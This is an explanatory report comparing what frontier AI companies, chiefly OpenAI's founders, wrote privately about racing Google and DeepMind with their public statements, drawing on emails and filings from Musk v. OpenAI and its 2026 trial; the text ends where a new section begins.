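# What AI companies said in private and in public about racing to build advanced AI

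## How did the companies' private reasoning become public?

A small number of companies train the world's most capable AI models, and since 2023 lawsuits, leaks and fundraising papers have made many of their internal messages public. Much of this correspondence is about which rival the companies' leaders feared and how fast they meant to move to stay ahead. In the same years, these leaders gave speeches and interviews about building AI safely and for everyone's benefit. Readers can now compare the private and public statements, at least for the months the documents cover.

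A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Six companies matter here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google makes Gemini, chiefly through its laboratory DeepMind. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and also builds its own models. Meta, which owns Facebook, released the Llama models, and Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) uses a stricter one, a "better-than-human form of AI".

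Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The next year Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit rival. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they founded it because they worried that one person or one for-profit company might control advanced AI. In their emails they wrote about Google in particular. By 2017 they had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023.

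Two more competitors came out of the same group of people. Seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, and Musk launched xAI in 2023; it now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. A single lawsuit has made so many files public partly because people who went on to run competing companies had once written to each other as colleagues.

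### Race reasoning and the document pair

Race reasoning is an argument for building AI faster or first because a rival would otherwise get there. Wanting to sell more subscriptions does not count. Race reasoning is not discreditable in itself, because someone who thinks AGI is dangerous may sincerely believe that a careful developer should reach it before a careless one. The narrower question is whether a company gave the public the same reasons its leaders gave one another.

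This report pairs each private document with a public statement by the same company on the same matter, close in date. The dates need to be close because people change their minds. An email from 2017 and an interview from 2023 may differ only because new evidence emerged in the six years between them.

An invented example shows the four possible results of comparing a company's private and public reasons. In March the chief executive of a company called Alder writes to her board that Alder should train a much larger model at once. Her main reason is that a competitor will otherwise release one first, and her lesser reason is that hospitals have asked for it. In April Alder explains the decision in a blog post. If the post gives both reasons and puts the competitor first, the result is a match. If it gives the hospitals and leaves out the competitor, the result is an omission. If it has ten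 paragraphs on hospitals and half a sentence on "a competitive field", the result is a change of emphasis, because both reasons appear but their weights are reversed. The result is a contradiction if the private and public claims cannot both be true, as when the chief executive tells a reporter in April that no competitor's plans played any part in the decision.

A single word can determine whether a public statement omits a private reason or contradicts it. "We are building this for hospitals" leaves room for other reasons, but adding "only" before "for hospitals" rules them out. Omission is probably the easiest result to report too often, since no blog post lists every consideration, so it matters how important the missing reason was in private.

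An announced reversal is a policy change that the company itself makes public. For example, a hypothetical company called Alder might promise in January not to train larger models until it has better safety tests, then announce in September that it is dropping the promise because competitors have moved ahead. Both statements and the reason for the change are public, so there is no gap between a private account and a public one, though critics may be right to call it a broken promise. A gap would appear only if, say, a June board memo showed that Alder had already dropped the policy while its spokespeople kept repeating it.

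### The routes by which documents surface

Lawsuits have produced the largest disclosures. In discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, lawyers collect years of emails, chat messages and notes that people wrote with no thought of publication. Most of this material stays between the parties, but a document becomes public when one of them attaches it to a filing or submits it to the court as evidence. The judge can also decide before trial what evidence the jury may hear, in response to requests called motions in limine. In Musk's case against OpenAI, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) dealt with both sides' motions in limine and a defence motion to exclude four opinions of Musk's damages expert.

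Court documents tend to be candid and written at the time of the events, but opposing legal teams chose them to win a specific argument. In Musk's case, that argument was about a charity and its money. The Los Angeles Times noted that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made it clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. The record is therefore likely to cover control and funding more fully than safety. Other useful exhibits have come from suits that were not about racing, such as the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business and a copyright case that authors brought against Meta.

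A company may also publish its own correspondence, usually to answer an accusation. OpenAI did this in March 2024, days after Musk first sued. The text of such emails is likely to be genuine, because the other party can check it. But the company chooses which emails to publish, and readers can't know what it left out.

Leaks to reporters tend to involve recent documents, often a memo or chat message to staff, so they show leaders explaining a decision to the people who must carry it out. The public may see only the passages a reporter quotes, and generally doesn't learn who leaked the document or why.

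Investor documents are private too, but companies write them to raise money. A start-up seeking billions has a strong incentive to tell investors that the winner will pull far ahead and that it expects to win. An argument about the race in a pitch deck shows what the company thought would persuade investors. Other evidence is needed to tell whether executives also based their decisions on it.

A company files a prospectus, known in the United States as an S-1, with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Lawyers review each sentence and list risks at length, so the prose is guarded, but legal liability for misstatements discourages outright falsehoods. Once public, a prospectus can be compared with the company's private documents, and it is held to a stricter standard than a blog post. Prospectuses emerged late as a possible source. The Los Angeles Times reported after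 the May 2026 verdict that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were all planning share offerings.

| Date | Company | What came out | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Anthropic | Reporters obtain a fundraising document about the company's next models | Investor document, leaked |
| May 2023 | Google | A researcher's memo on the threat from open-source models reaches the public | Leak |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | The company publishes founders' emails in reply to Musk's first suit | Selective release |
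| April 2024 | Microsoft | A 2019 email to top executives about Google's lead in AI emerges from the search antitrust case | Exhibit |
| November 2024 | OpenAI | Musk's amended complaint brings out more of the founders' emails | Court filing |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | The company answers with a further set of emails and messages | Selective release |
| January 2025 | Meta | Internal messages about catching up with OpenAI's GPT-4 emerge from the authors' copyright suit | Discovery |
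| February 2025 | Google | Reporters obtain a memo to staff from co-founder Sergey Brin on the race to AGI | Leak |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Reporters obtain a message to staff from chief executive Dario Amodei about investment from Gulf states | Leak |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Musk's lawyers file texts from 2023 between Altman and Shivon Zilis, a former board member | Discovery |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Filings before the trial bring out parts of Brockman's private diary | Discovery |
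| April–May 2026 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Lawyers show emails, diary entries and texts in open court, and executives testify under oath | Exhibits and testimony |
| 30 April 2026 | xAI | Musk testifies that xAI "partly" used OpenAI's models in training Grok | Testimony |

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024 and withdrew that suit in June. He filed a new complaint in federal court on 5 August 2024 and amended it on 14 November to add Zilis and xAI as plaintiffs, according to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). The order summarises his central allegation, which is that Altman and Brockman exploited his altruism to lure him into funding the venture while only pretending to share his concerns. Musk gave $38 million in OpenAI's early years. According to AP, OpenAI responded that nobody had ever promised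 to keep the organisation a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have sole control.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling the threshold question, whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, "a toss-up", so he had not shown that he was likely to win. She also pointed to signs that Musk had once considered carrying out such a conversion himself. But she offered an early trial because she thought the public interest at stake was serious. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims on 9 April.

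The November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that by the eve of trial the judge, at Musk's request, had let only two go forward: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, with a related claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm (some later reports said $150 billion), Altman and Brockman removed, and OpenAI returned to nonprofit status.

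Jury selection opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Schrager explained in the legal newspaper *Daily Journal* that Gonzalez Rogers had split the trial in two, with a jury hearing the evidence on liability and the judge alone hearing the evidence on remedies. The nine jurors were advisory, so their verdict guided the judge but did not bind her. They heard about three weeks of testimony from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and former OpenAI board members, among others. On the morning of 18 May they deliberated for less than two hours. The clerk interrupted the damages expert, an hour into his testimony in the remedies phase, to say that the jury had reached a verdict.

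The jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. His claims could survive only if the harm to him occurred after certain cut-off dates, and the jury found that it occurred earlier. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the first count had a cut-off in August 2021, the third in November of that year and the second in August 2022. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She told the court that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, and she issued her written order on 20 May.

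No court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The verdict form put the time limit first, and Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, explains that jurors who found a claim late did not need to consider its merits. They never decided whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone breached it or whether Microsoft helped. They also did not reach OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", its charge that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. So neither side can cite the verdict as a finding about what the founders intended. Musk called it a "calendar technicality", The Decoder (2026) reported. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk's description is closer to what the jurors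 answered on the form, though the finding that he waited too long fits poorly with his account of a betrayal behind his back.

Musk immediately announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but he does not appear to have done so yet. A party normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing, and the May ruling is not one because other claims remain open. On 19 May Musk's lawyers asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims already decided, under Rule 54(b) of the federal procedural rules. According to Mondaq, whose account runs to at least 10 August 2026, she had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Some headlines suggest that he has appealed, partly because xAI gave notice of an appeal in July. That appeal is in a different lawsuit, over trade secrets, which a San Francisco judge had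 dismissed twice, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

The rest of the original case continues. Musk and xAI still accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding its rivals. In June Gonzalez Rogers voiced doubt about those claims, given the "fierce competition" in the industry, but asked for fuller argument before deciding. OpenAI's counterclaims are also pending, and Musk and xAI denied the main allegations in them on 10 August. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge from Alabama according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. The talks are confidential, and Proctor will tell the court only whether they took place and whether they settled the dispute. A settlement would probably end the most productive source of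 internal OpenAI documents so far, while an antitrust trial could add new ones about how OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with their competitors.

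## What did OpenAI's founders write about beating DeepMind, and what did they tell the public?

The emails made public in 2024 run from May 2015, half a year before OpenAI's launch, through 2018, the year Musk left the board. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote most of them. At the launch Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Brockman was chief technology officer and Sutskever was research director, so they also wrote or approved OpenAI's public statements. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the discussion forum LessWrong, combines the court's copies with those OpenAI released. Its compiler says they checked every email for accuracy.

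The written record is incomplete because some passages are redacted and the founders often moved difficult subjects to a phone call or a meeting. In December 2018, Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but preferred "not to put either of those in email".

The table sets each private document beside the nearest public text. None of the pairs is a contradiction.

| Private document | Public text | Result |
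|---|---|---|
| Altman, 25 May 2015: AI is coming anyway, so someone other than Google should be first | Launch post, 11 December 2015 | Omission |
| Brockman, 22 November 2015: entering as a neutral group is the best way to become a leader | Launch post | Match on both aims, omission of the link between them |
| Musk, 22 November 2015: announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook | Launch post | Match on the pledge, omission of the reason for its size |
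| Sutskever, 2 January 2016: share less later for safety, share now to recruit | Answers for *Wired*, March 2016 | Match on safety, omission of recruitment |
| Musk, February 2016: a DeepMind victory would be very bad news | Musk's comment for *The New York Times*, April 2016 | Match on concentrated power, omission of DeepMind |
| Brockman and Sutskever, 20 September 2017: the goal is to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" | OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | Change of emphasis |
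| Sutskever, 12 July 2017: secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage" | OpenAI Charter | Change of emphasis |
| Brockman, 31 January 2018: moral high ground is the biggest tool, and no race is worth destroying the world | OpenAI Charter | Match on the race, omission of the tool |

### A launch without a rival

Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he said, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would receive start-up-style pay if the project succeeded.

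A month later Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the project had started. He wrote that he could then release it with a message saying the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

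Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI in a post on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). They wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did the world would need "a leading research institution which can prioritize a good outcome for all". They hoped OpenAI would become one. A careful reader could infer that the founders wanted to lead and distrusted institutions that put their own interests first. But the post does not mention Google or the argument that someone will build AI anyway. Leaving out that argument was a substantial omission, because in May it had been Altman's whole case for starting the project.

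Earlier drafts of the launch post came a little closer to the founders' private reason. Three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman an opening paragraph about ensuring that the power of AI "is not overly concentrated". Altman's version used the words "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The published post replaced this warning with a hope that AI would spread broadly and evenly. The founders had also drafted a line telling recruits that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but the final text has "the work is difficult" instead.

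Nobody wrote down why the line about pay was removed, but Altman was thinking about pay that week. Two hours before the post was published, he told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's whole team "to try to kill it", and asked to add $100,000 to $200,000 a year to each person's pay. The next day the company gave each member of the founding team $100,000 and, as Brockman later told Musk, asked them to promise to ignore every counteroffer. On the afternoon of the post, Musk wrote to the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well". OpenAI did not tell the public about any opponents that day.

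Musk talked publicly about the danger of concentrated power. In an interview at the launch, quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, he argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have "AI superpower". This was a more general version of the founders' worry about Google. The Verge (2024) read the emails as showing that the founders feared one particular company and had to win researchers away from it, and the launch-day messages support that reading.

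### The neutral newcomer and the billion dollars

Brockman had sent Musk an early draft of the launch post on 22 November. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group", collaborate widely and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added in brackets that he thought this was the best way "to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution".

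In the public launch post, Brockman and Sutskever promised to collaborate freely with other institutions and said they hoped OpenAI would become a leading one. They left out the connection between the two, that a reputation for neutrality would help OpenAI to lead. The bracketed remark can be read as cynical, with neutrality used to disguise a wish to compete. It may equally mean that its writer sincerely valued neutrality and also saw its advantages. The post did not claim that OpenAI had no preference about which laboratory reached AGI first, which would have contradicted the founders' emails.

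The founders thought appearing independent was worth money. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would "evangelize" Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel nauseous. He accepted a revised deal for about $50 million of computing on condition that Microsoft did not use it "in active messaging". He added that not seeming to be Microsoft's marketing arm was worth far more than the discount.

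In response to Brockman's November draft, Musk suggested making the post appeal more to ordinary readers, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment, added "This is real," and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not.

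The launch post lists nine donors, among them Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, who had together "committed $1 billion". It adds that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the sum in the next few years. Some press reports left this out. Higginbotham's *Fortune* article, *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (2015), reported that several technology giants had "banded together to invest $1 billion". But the launch story in the online magazine Backchannel did say that the donors would pay over a long period, in a line that pbokelly (2015) quoted in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers*.

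The funders never paid most of the announced sum. OpenAI (2024) wrote in a March post that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, is about 14 percent of the sum announced.

A pledge can fall through later without having been false when the donors made it. Musk privately offered to cover any shortfall, which is consistent with the public claim if he meant it, and he withdrew his funding only in September 2017, during a quarrel about control. Musk chose the figure with Google's and Facebook's budgets in mind, but the post leaves that out. The emails don't list what each donor had promised. If a list showed that the other eight had pledged very little, the statement that "these funders" had committed the money would look much worse, because it would have depended mostly on Musk's offer.

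### Openness, for safety and for hiring

At the launch, OpenAI told researchers it would strongly encourage them to publish. Three weeks later, someone whose name is redacted in the court's copy of the message wrote to Musk to object. The writer warned that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make the world more dangerous, and sent a link to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex.

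Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders on 2 January 2016, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He explained that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system's abilities increase sharply over a very short time. If this can happen, and if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, he reasoned, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

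In March a fact checker from *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote in a draft reply, which he sent to Musk, that OpenAI would always do whatever was likely to benefit the world most. For now that meant giving its research away, but later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". The fact checker also asked whether putting the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible was humanity's best chance. Brockman thought that many AI systems of similar ability might keep a bad actor in check, but he did not "claim we have all the answers". Musk thought the draft sounded good.

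Brockman's answer and Sutskever's email agree on safety. Brockman warned readers that OpenAI might publish less, as it later did. He also gave the benefit to the world as a reason for sharing research now, whereas Sutskever gave only recruitment in his email.

OpenAI competed with DeepMind most directly in hiring. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that one Google researcher earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered someone else about $1.25 million. OpenAI was offering new hires $175,000 and a $125,000 bonus. It could not match the highest offers, so the freedom to publish helped it compete for researchers.

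The same gap appears in OpenAI's later account of Sutskever's email. In the main text of its March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted him as far as "not share the science" and stopped just before the words about recruitment. The shortened quotation makes his view of openness seem to be only about safety. OpenAI hardly concealed the rest, since a numbered reference leads readers to the email.

The wording of the launch post has also changed. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase a day later. On OpenAI's current page, the sentence ends "as possible", without "safely" or a note about the edit. The original wording reflects better on OpenAI because it shows that the founders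 put a safety limit on openness from the first day.

OpenAI went further on an undated mission page from the years when Musk was still one of its sponsors. It promised not to "keep information private for private benefit" and said it expected to withhold technology only over safety concerns. One private email comes close to contradicting this. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI could not compete with Google but went on publishing, it might be helping Google "for free". That is a competitive reason for secrecy. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and called Karpathy "exactly right", though his comment was mostly about Tesla as a source of money. No reply in the archive shows that anyone running OpenAI adopted Karpathy's reason, so his email does not show that they privately contradicted the public promise,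 whereas a similar email from Altman would.

### DeepMind as the opponent

Musk wrote about DeepMind more often and more anxiously than anyone else. On 19 February 2016 he estimated that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and he advised his colleagues to overestimate rather than underestimate competitors. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant in six to nine months so that talented people would take notice. Sutskever replied more calmly that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that OpenAI had "a not unreasonable plan" for a result that would change the field.

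Two days later Brockman asked how far to raise salaries. Musk told him to do whatever it took, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Musk's public version came in April, after a colleague of the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd asked for his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called his fears of AI "hysterical". Musk drafted a comment saying that AI's power needed to be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He wrote that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI. He had given Brockman the same reason in February, but the April comment didn't name DeepMind or express the same urgency. Of all the pairs of private and public statements from before the Charter,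 this one is probably the closest match.

By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive with a majority of the shares. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create such a dictatorship, and said they shared that fear. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

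This email is unusually strong evidence because its writers admitted things that reflected badly on them. They wrote that they had not raised their doubts earlier partly because they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They also asked Altman whether AGI was "truly" his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* focuses on these suspicions, which show how far the founders' fear of one person in control extended to each other. Brockman's diary, which came out before the 2026 trial, gives more detail about those weeks.

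The nearest public counterpart is the Charter of April 2018, in which OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It came seven months after the private text, and Musk had left the board in the meantime. Brockman and Sutskever had privately described avoiding a dictatorship as half of OpenAI's purpose, but the Charter gives the concern only part of one clause among many. It also doesn't indicate that the founders had two specific people in mind.

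The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared in 2016 and 2017, but they are poor evidence about DeepMind and contain very little support for the charge against Hassabis. Musk asserted that DeepMind had a philosophy of one mind ruling the world, and his colleagues agreed, but nobody in the archive cited anything Hassabis had said or done. Readers who discussed the *OpenAI Email Archives* on LessWrong were puzzled by the focus on him. One called his values "quite standard humanist ones", and another suggested that the founders mainly objected to any single system without an equal, whoever controlled it.

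### The hardware plan of July 2017

For its first year or so, OpenAI expected talent and ideas to decide the contest. Sutskever changed his mind in 2017. That June, he told Musk that researchers could now link hundreds of processors to run one very large experiment quickly, and that the smallest cluster a serious competitor needed had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

On 12 July he sent Musk and Brockman an email called "The business of building AGI". OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and he estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000. He wrote that to be "in the business of building safe AGI", OpenAI had to produce the best AI results every year, get 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

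Sutskever had two possible sources of hardware in mind. A person whose name is redacted in the archive believed he could build a four-chip card that would put OpenAI almost level with Google. Sutskever thought the chip start-up Cerebras had a far better design, and that exclusive access to it would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". The next day, Brockman and Musk discussed a merger with Cerebras. These plans would take a great deal of money, but Sutskever believed that less than $10 billion of hardware might ultimately be enough for AGI. With the funding, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

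OpenAI also told the public that it wanted to be in front, and why. It wrote on its mission page that being at the forefront of the field would let it influence how AGI came about. In the Charter, nine months after Sutskever's email, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It added that it expected to need "substantial resources".

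The Charter and the plan differ on how far ahead OpenAI should be. Several laboratories can be at the cutting edge at once, but exclusive use of the best chip would have kept the others behind. That is hard to reconcile with the launch post's talk of free collaboration. The public silence about Cerebras proves little, because companies do not normally announce a merger before they have negotiated it. But the ambition to hold an overwhelming lead was a matter of strategy, and the Charter states a much milder aim.

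On 21 July Musk forwarded a newspaper report on Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI stay a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company with its own hardware in 2018, and become a government project at some unknown date.

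### The moral high ground and the Charter

By January 2018, the talks about a for-profit had failed and Musk was losing patience. On January 31, he told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that everyone except Google faced irrelevance without dramatic action. Brockman replied that night with a plan for custom hardware, a huge data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020. He also described the moral high ground as "our biggest tool".

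To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, since its duty was to humanity. It should also put more effort into safety, where other institutions had only a "fig leaf". "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He said OpenAI needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan meaning that living under communist rule was better than dying in a nuclear war. OpenAI, he wrote, was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He also wanted it to give governments advice they could trust and to "be perceived" as a place that served the research community.

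On 2 April Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, which OpenAI planned to publish the following week. Musk replied that it sounded fine. In the Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would be decided case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The published text defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The April draft referred only to "creative work", a narrower test.

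The private and public accounts match on the central question. Brockman told Musk in January that losing the race was better than a catastrophe, and in April OpenAI's Charter publicly committed it to lose on purpose if the right competitor was about to win. The email suggests that the Charter was more than public relations, because Brockman made the same argument ten weeks earlier and had no reason to expect anyone but Musk to read it. But he was writing about what OpenAI needed to "communicate", and he had some reason to tell Musk what he wanted to hear, since Musk was a donor who worried about AI risk and was threatening to leave. The email still counts in OpenAI's favour, because in the same passage Brockman asked for more work on safety as well as a message about it.

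The Charter doesn't mention moral standing as an asset, though in January Brockman had ranked it as OpenAI's biggest tool in a plan for catching up with Google. The public could read the Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it as a limit on competition, but Brockman also saw that kind of restraint as a way to compete.

The promise also depended on which projects counted as value-aligned, and the Charter names no one outside OpenAI to decide that. Half a year earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that DeepMind's chief executive might create a dictatorship. If they still thought so in April, OpenAI would probably not have assisted the laboratory most likely to come close to AGI first, and readers of the Charter had no way to know this. The archive has no email on how the founders would have classed DeepMind in 2018, so this raises doubt about which projects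 the promise covered but doesn't prove that it was empty.

In March 2019, just over a year after Brockman had expressed hope that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, OpenAI announced that it was changing course. It created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn a limited return and the nonprofit owned anything above that limit. OpenAI said it wanted to raise more capital while still serving its mission.

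The promise to stop and assist lasted longer. According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, one version of the company's structure would have dropped the promise by default, and a later version kept it with the rest of the Charter. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

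### How OpenAI and Musk read the emails

OpenAI and Musk have used these emails mainly to fight about money and control. Neither had much to gain from asking whether the public got the full story in 2015, because Musk, like everyone else, had approved the plan for the launch post, the *Wired* answers and the draft Charter.

In its March 2024 post, OpenAI argued that AGI had turned out to need billions of dollars a year, that Musk knew this and agreed on a for-profit company, and that he left when he could not control it or merge it into Tesla. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported the company's view that he was lashing out after that failure. OpenAI (2024) told Musk "You can't sue your way to AGI" in its second release, that December. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk wanted for-profit structure in 2017* explained that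 this release came after Musk had asked a federal court to stop OpenAI's conversion.

The emails support much of this account. Musk wrote in September 2017 that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added in the same sentence that this would change quickly. He expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. OpenAI wrote in its heading for the episode that he demanded "absolute control", which is stronger than what he wrote but close to what Brockman and Sutskever told him at the time.

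OpenAI's choice of documents also affects how much readers learn about the race. The company itself published some of the frankest evidence about its ambitions in its December post, which includes the hardware plan, "Honest Thoughts" and the moral high ground email. Neither the December post nor the March post includes Altman's proposal to beat Google or Musk's admission that he was stressed about DeepMind, both of which came out through the lawsuit. In the main text of the March post, OpenAI quoted Musk on the billion dollars but cut his words about Google's and Facebook's spending.

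OpenAI made a smaller cut to its copy of Brockman's January 2018 email, blacking out his whole list of possible board members. The *OpenAI Email Archives* includes his remark that one candidate ran the Partnership on AI, an industry body "originally created by Demis to steal OpenAI's thunder". OpenAI may simply have wanted to protect her identity, but the cut also removed a sign of how personal the rivalry had become.

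Musk alleges in his complaint that the same history was a deception, and on that view Altman's line about Google was bait. In October 2022, Musk texted Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and wrote that OpenAI had seen no alternative to a new structure, given the capital it needed, and that it had offered Musk shares.

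The archive contains limited support for Musk's theory. Brockman and Sutskever doubted Altman's motives in 2017 and told him so. But Altman had proposed start-up-style pay as well as a nonprofit in his early emails, and Musk himself suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Musk also needed little persuading about Google, since he wrote the most fearful emails about DeepMind.

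Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* cites Altman's first email as evidence that the founders set OpenAI up to solve "the problem of profit-driven AGI development". The email supports a narrower claim. Altman wanted the technology to belong to the world, but the competitor he named was Google, and several kinds of company could try to keep Google from being first.

In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had recognised AGI's "tremendous benefits" and its risks. The letter's account of the founding still left out Google, six months after Musk's court filing had made Altman's email public.

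## What did the 2026 trial and later leaks add about OpenAI?

The lawsuit that made the founders' emails public later produced more personal material: Brockman's private journal, text messages between executives, and sworn testimony about how Altman treated OpenAI's board. Most of it was released between January and May 2026. It all came from court filings, open court or OpenAI's published replies, so none of it was strictly a leak.

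Much of the coverage treated this material as one story about character. Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no decisive evidence, and quoted Gonzalez Rogers as saying the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". But evidence that an executive wanted a billion dollars or misled his board doesn't show whether he had any view on a rival reaching AGI first. The table therefore gives the main subject of each item before comparing it with the nearest public statement.

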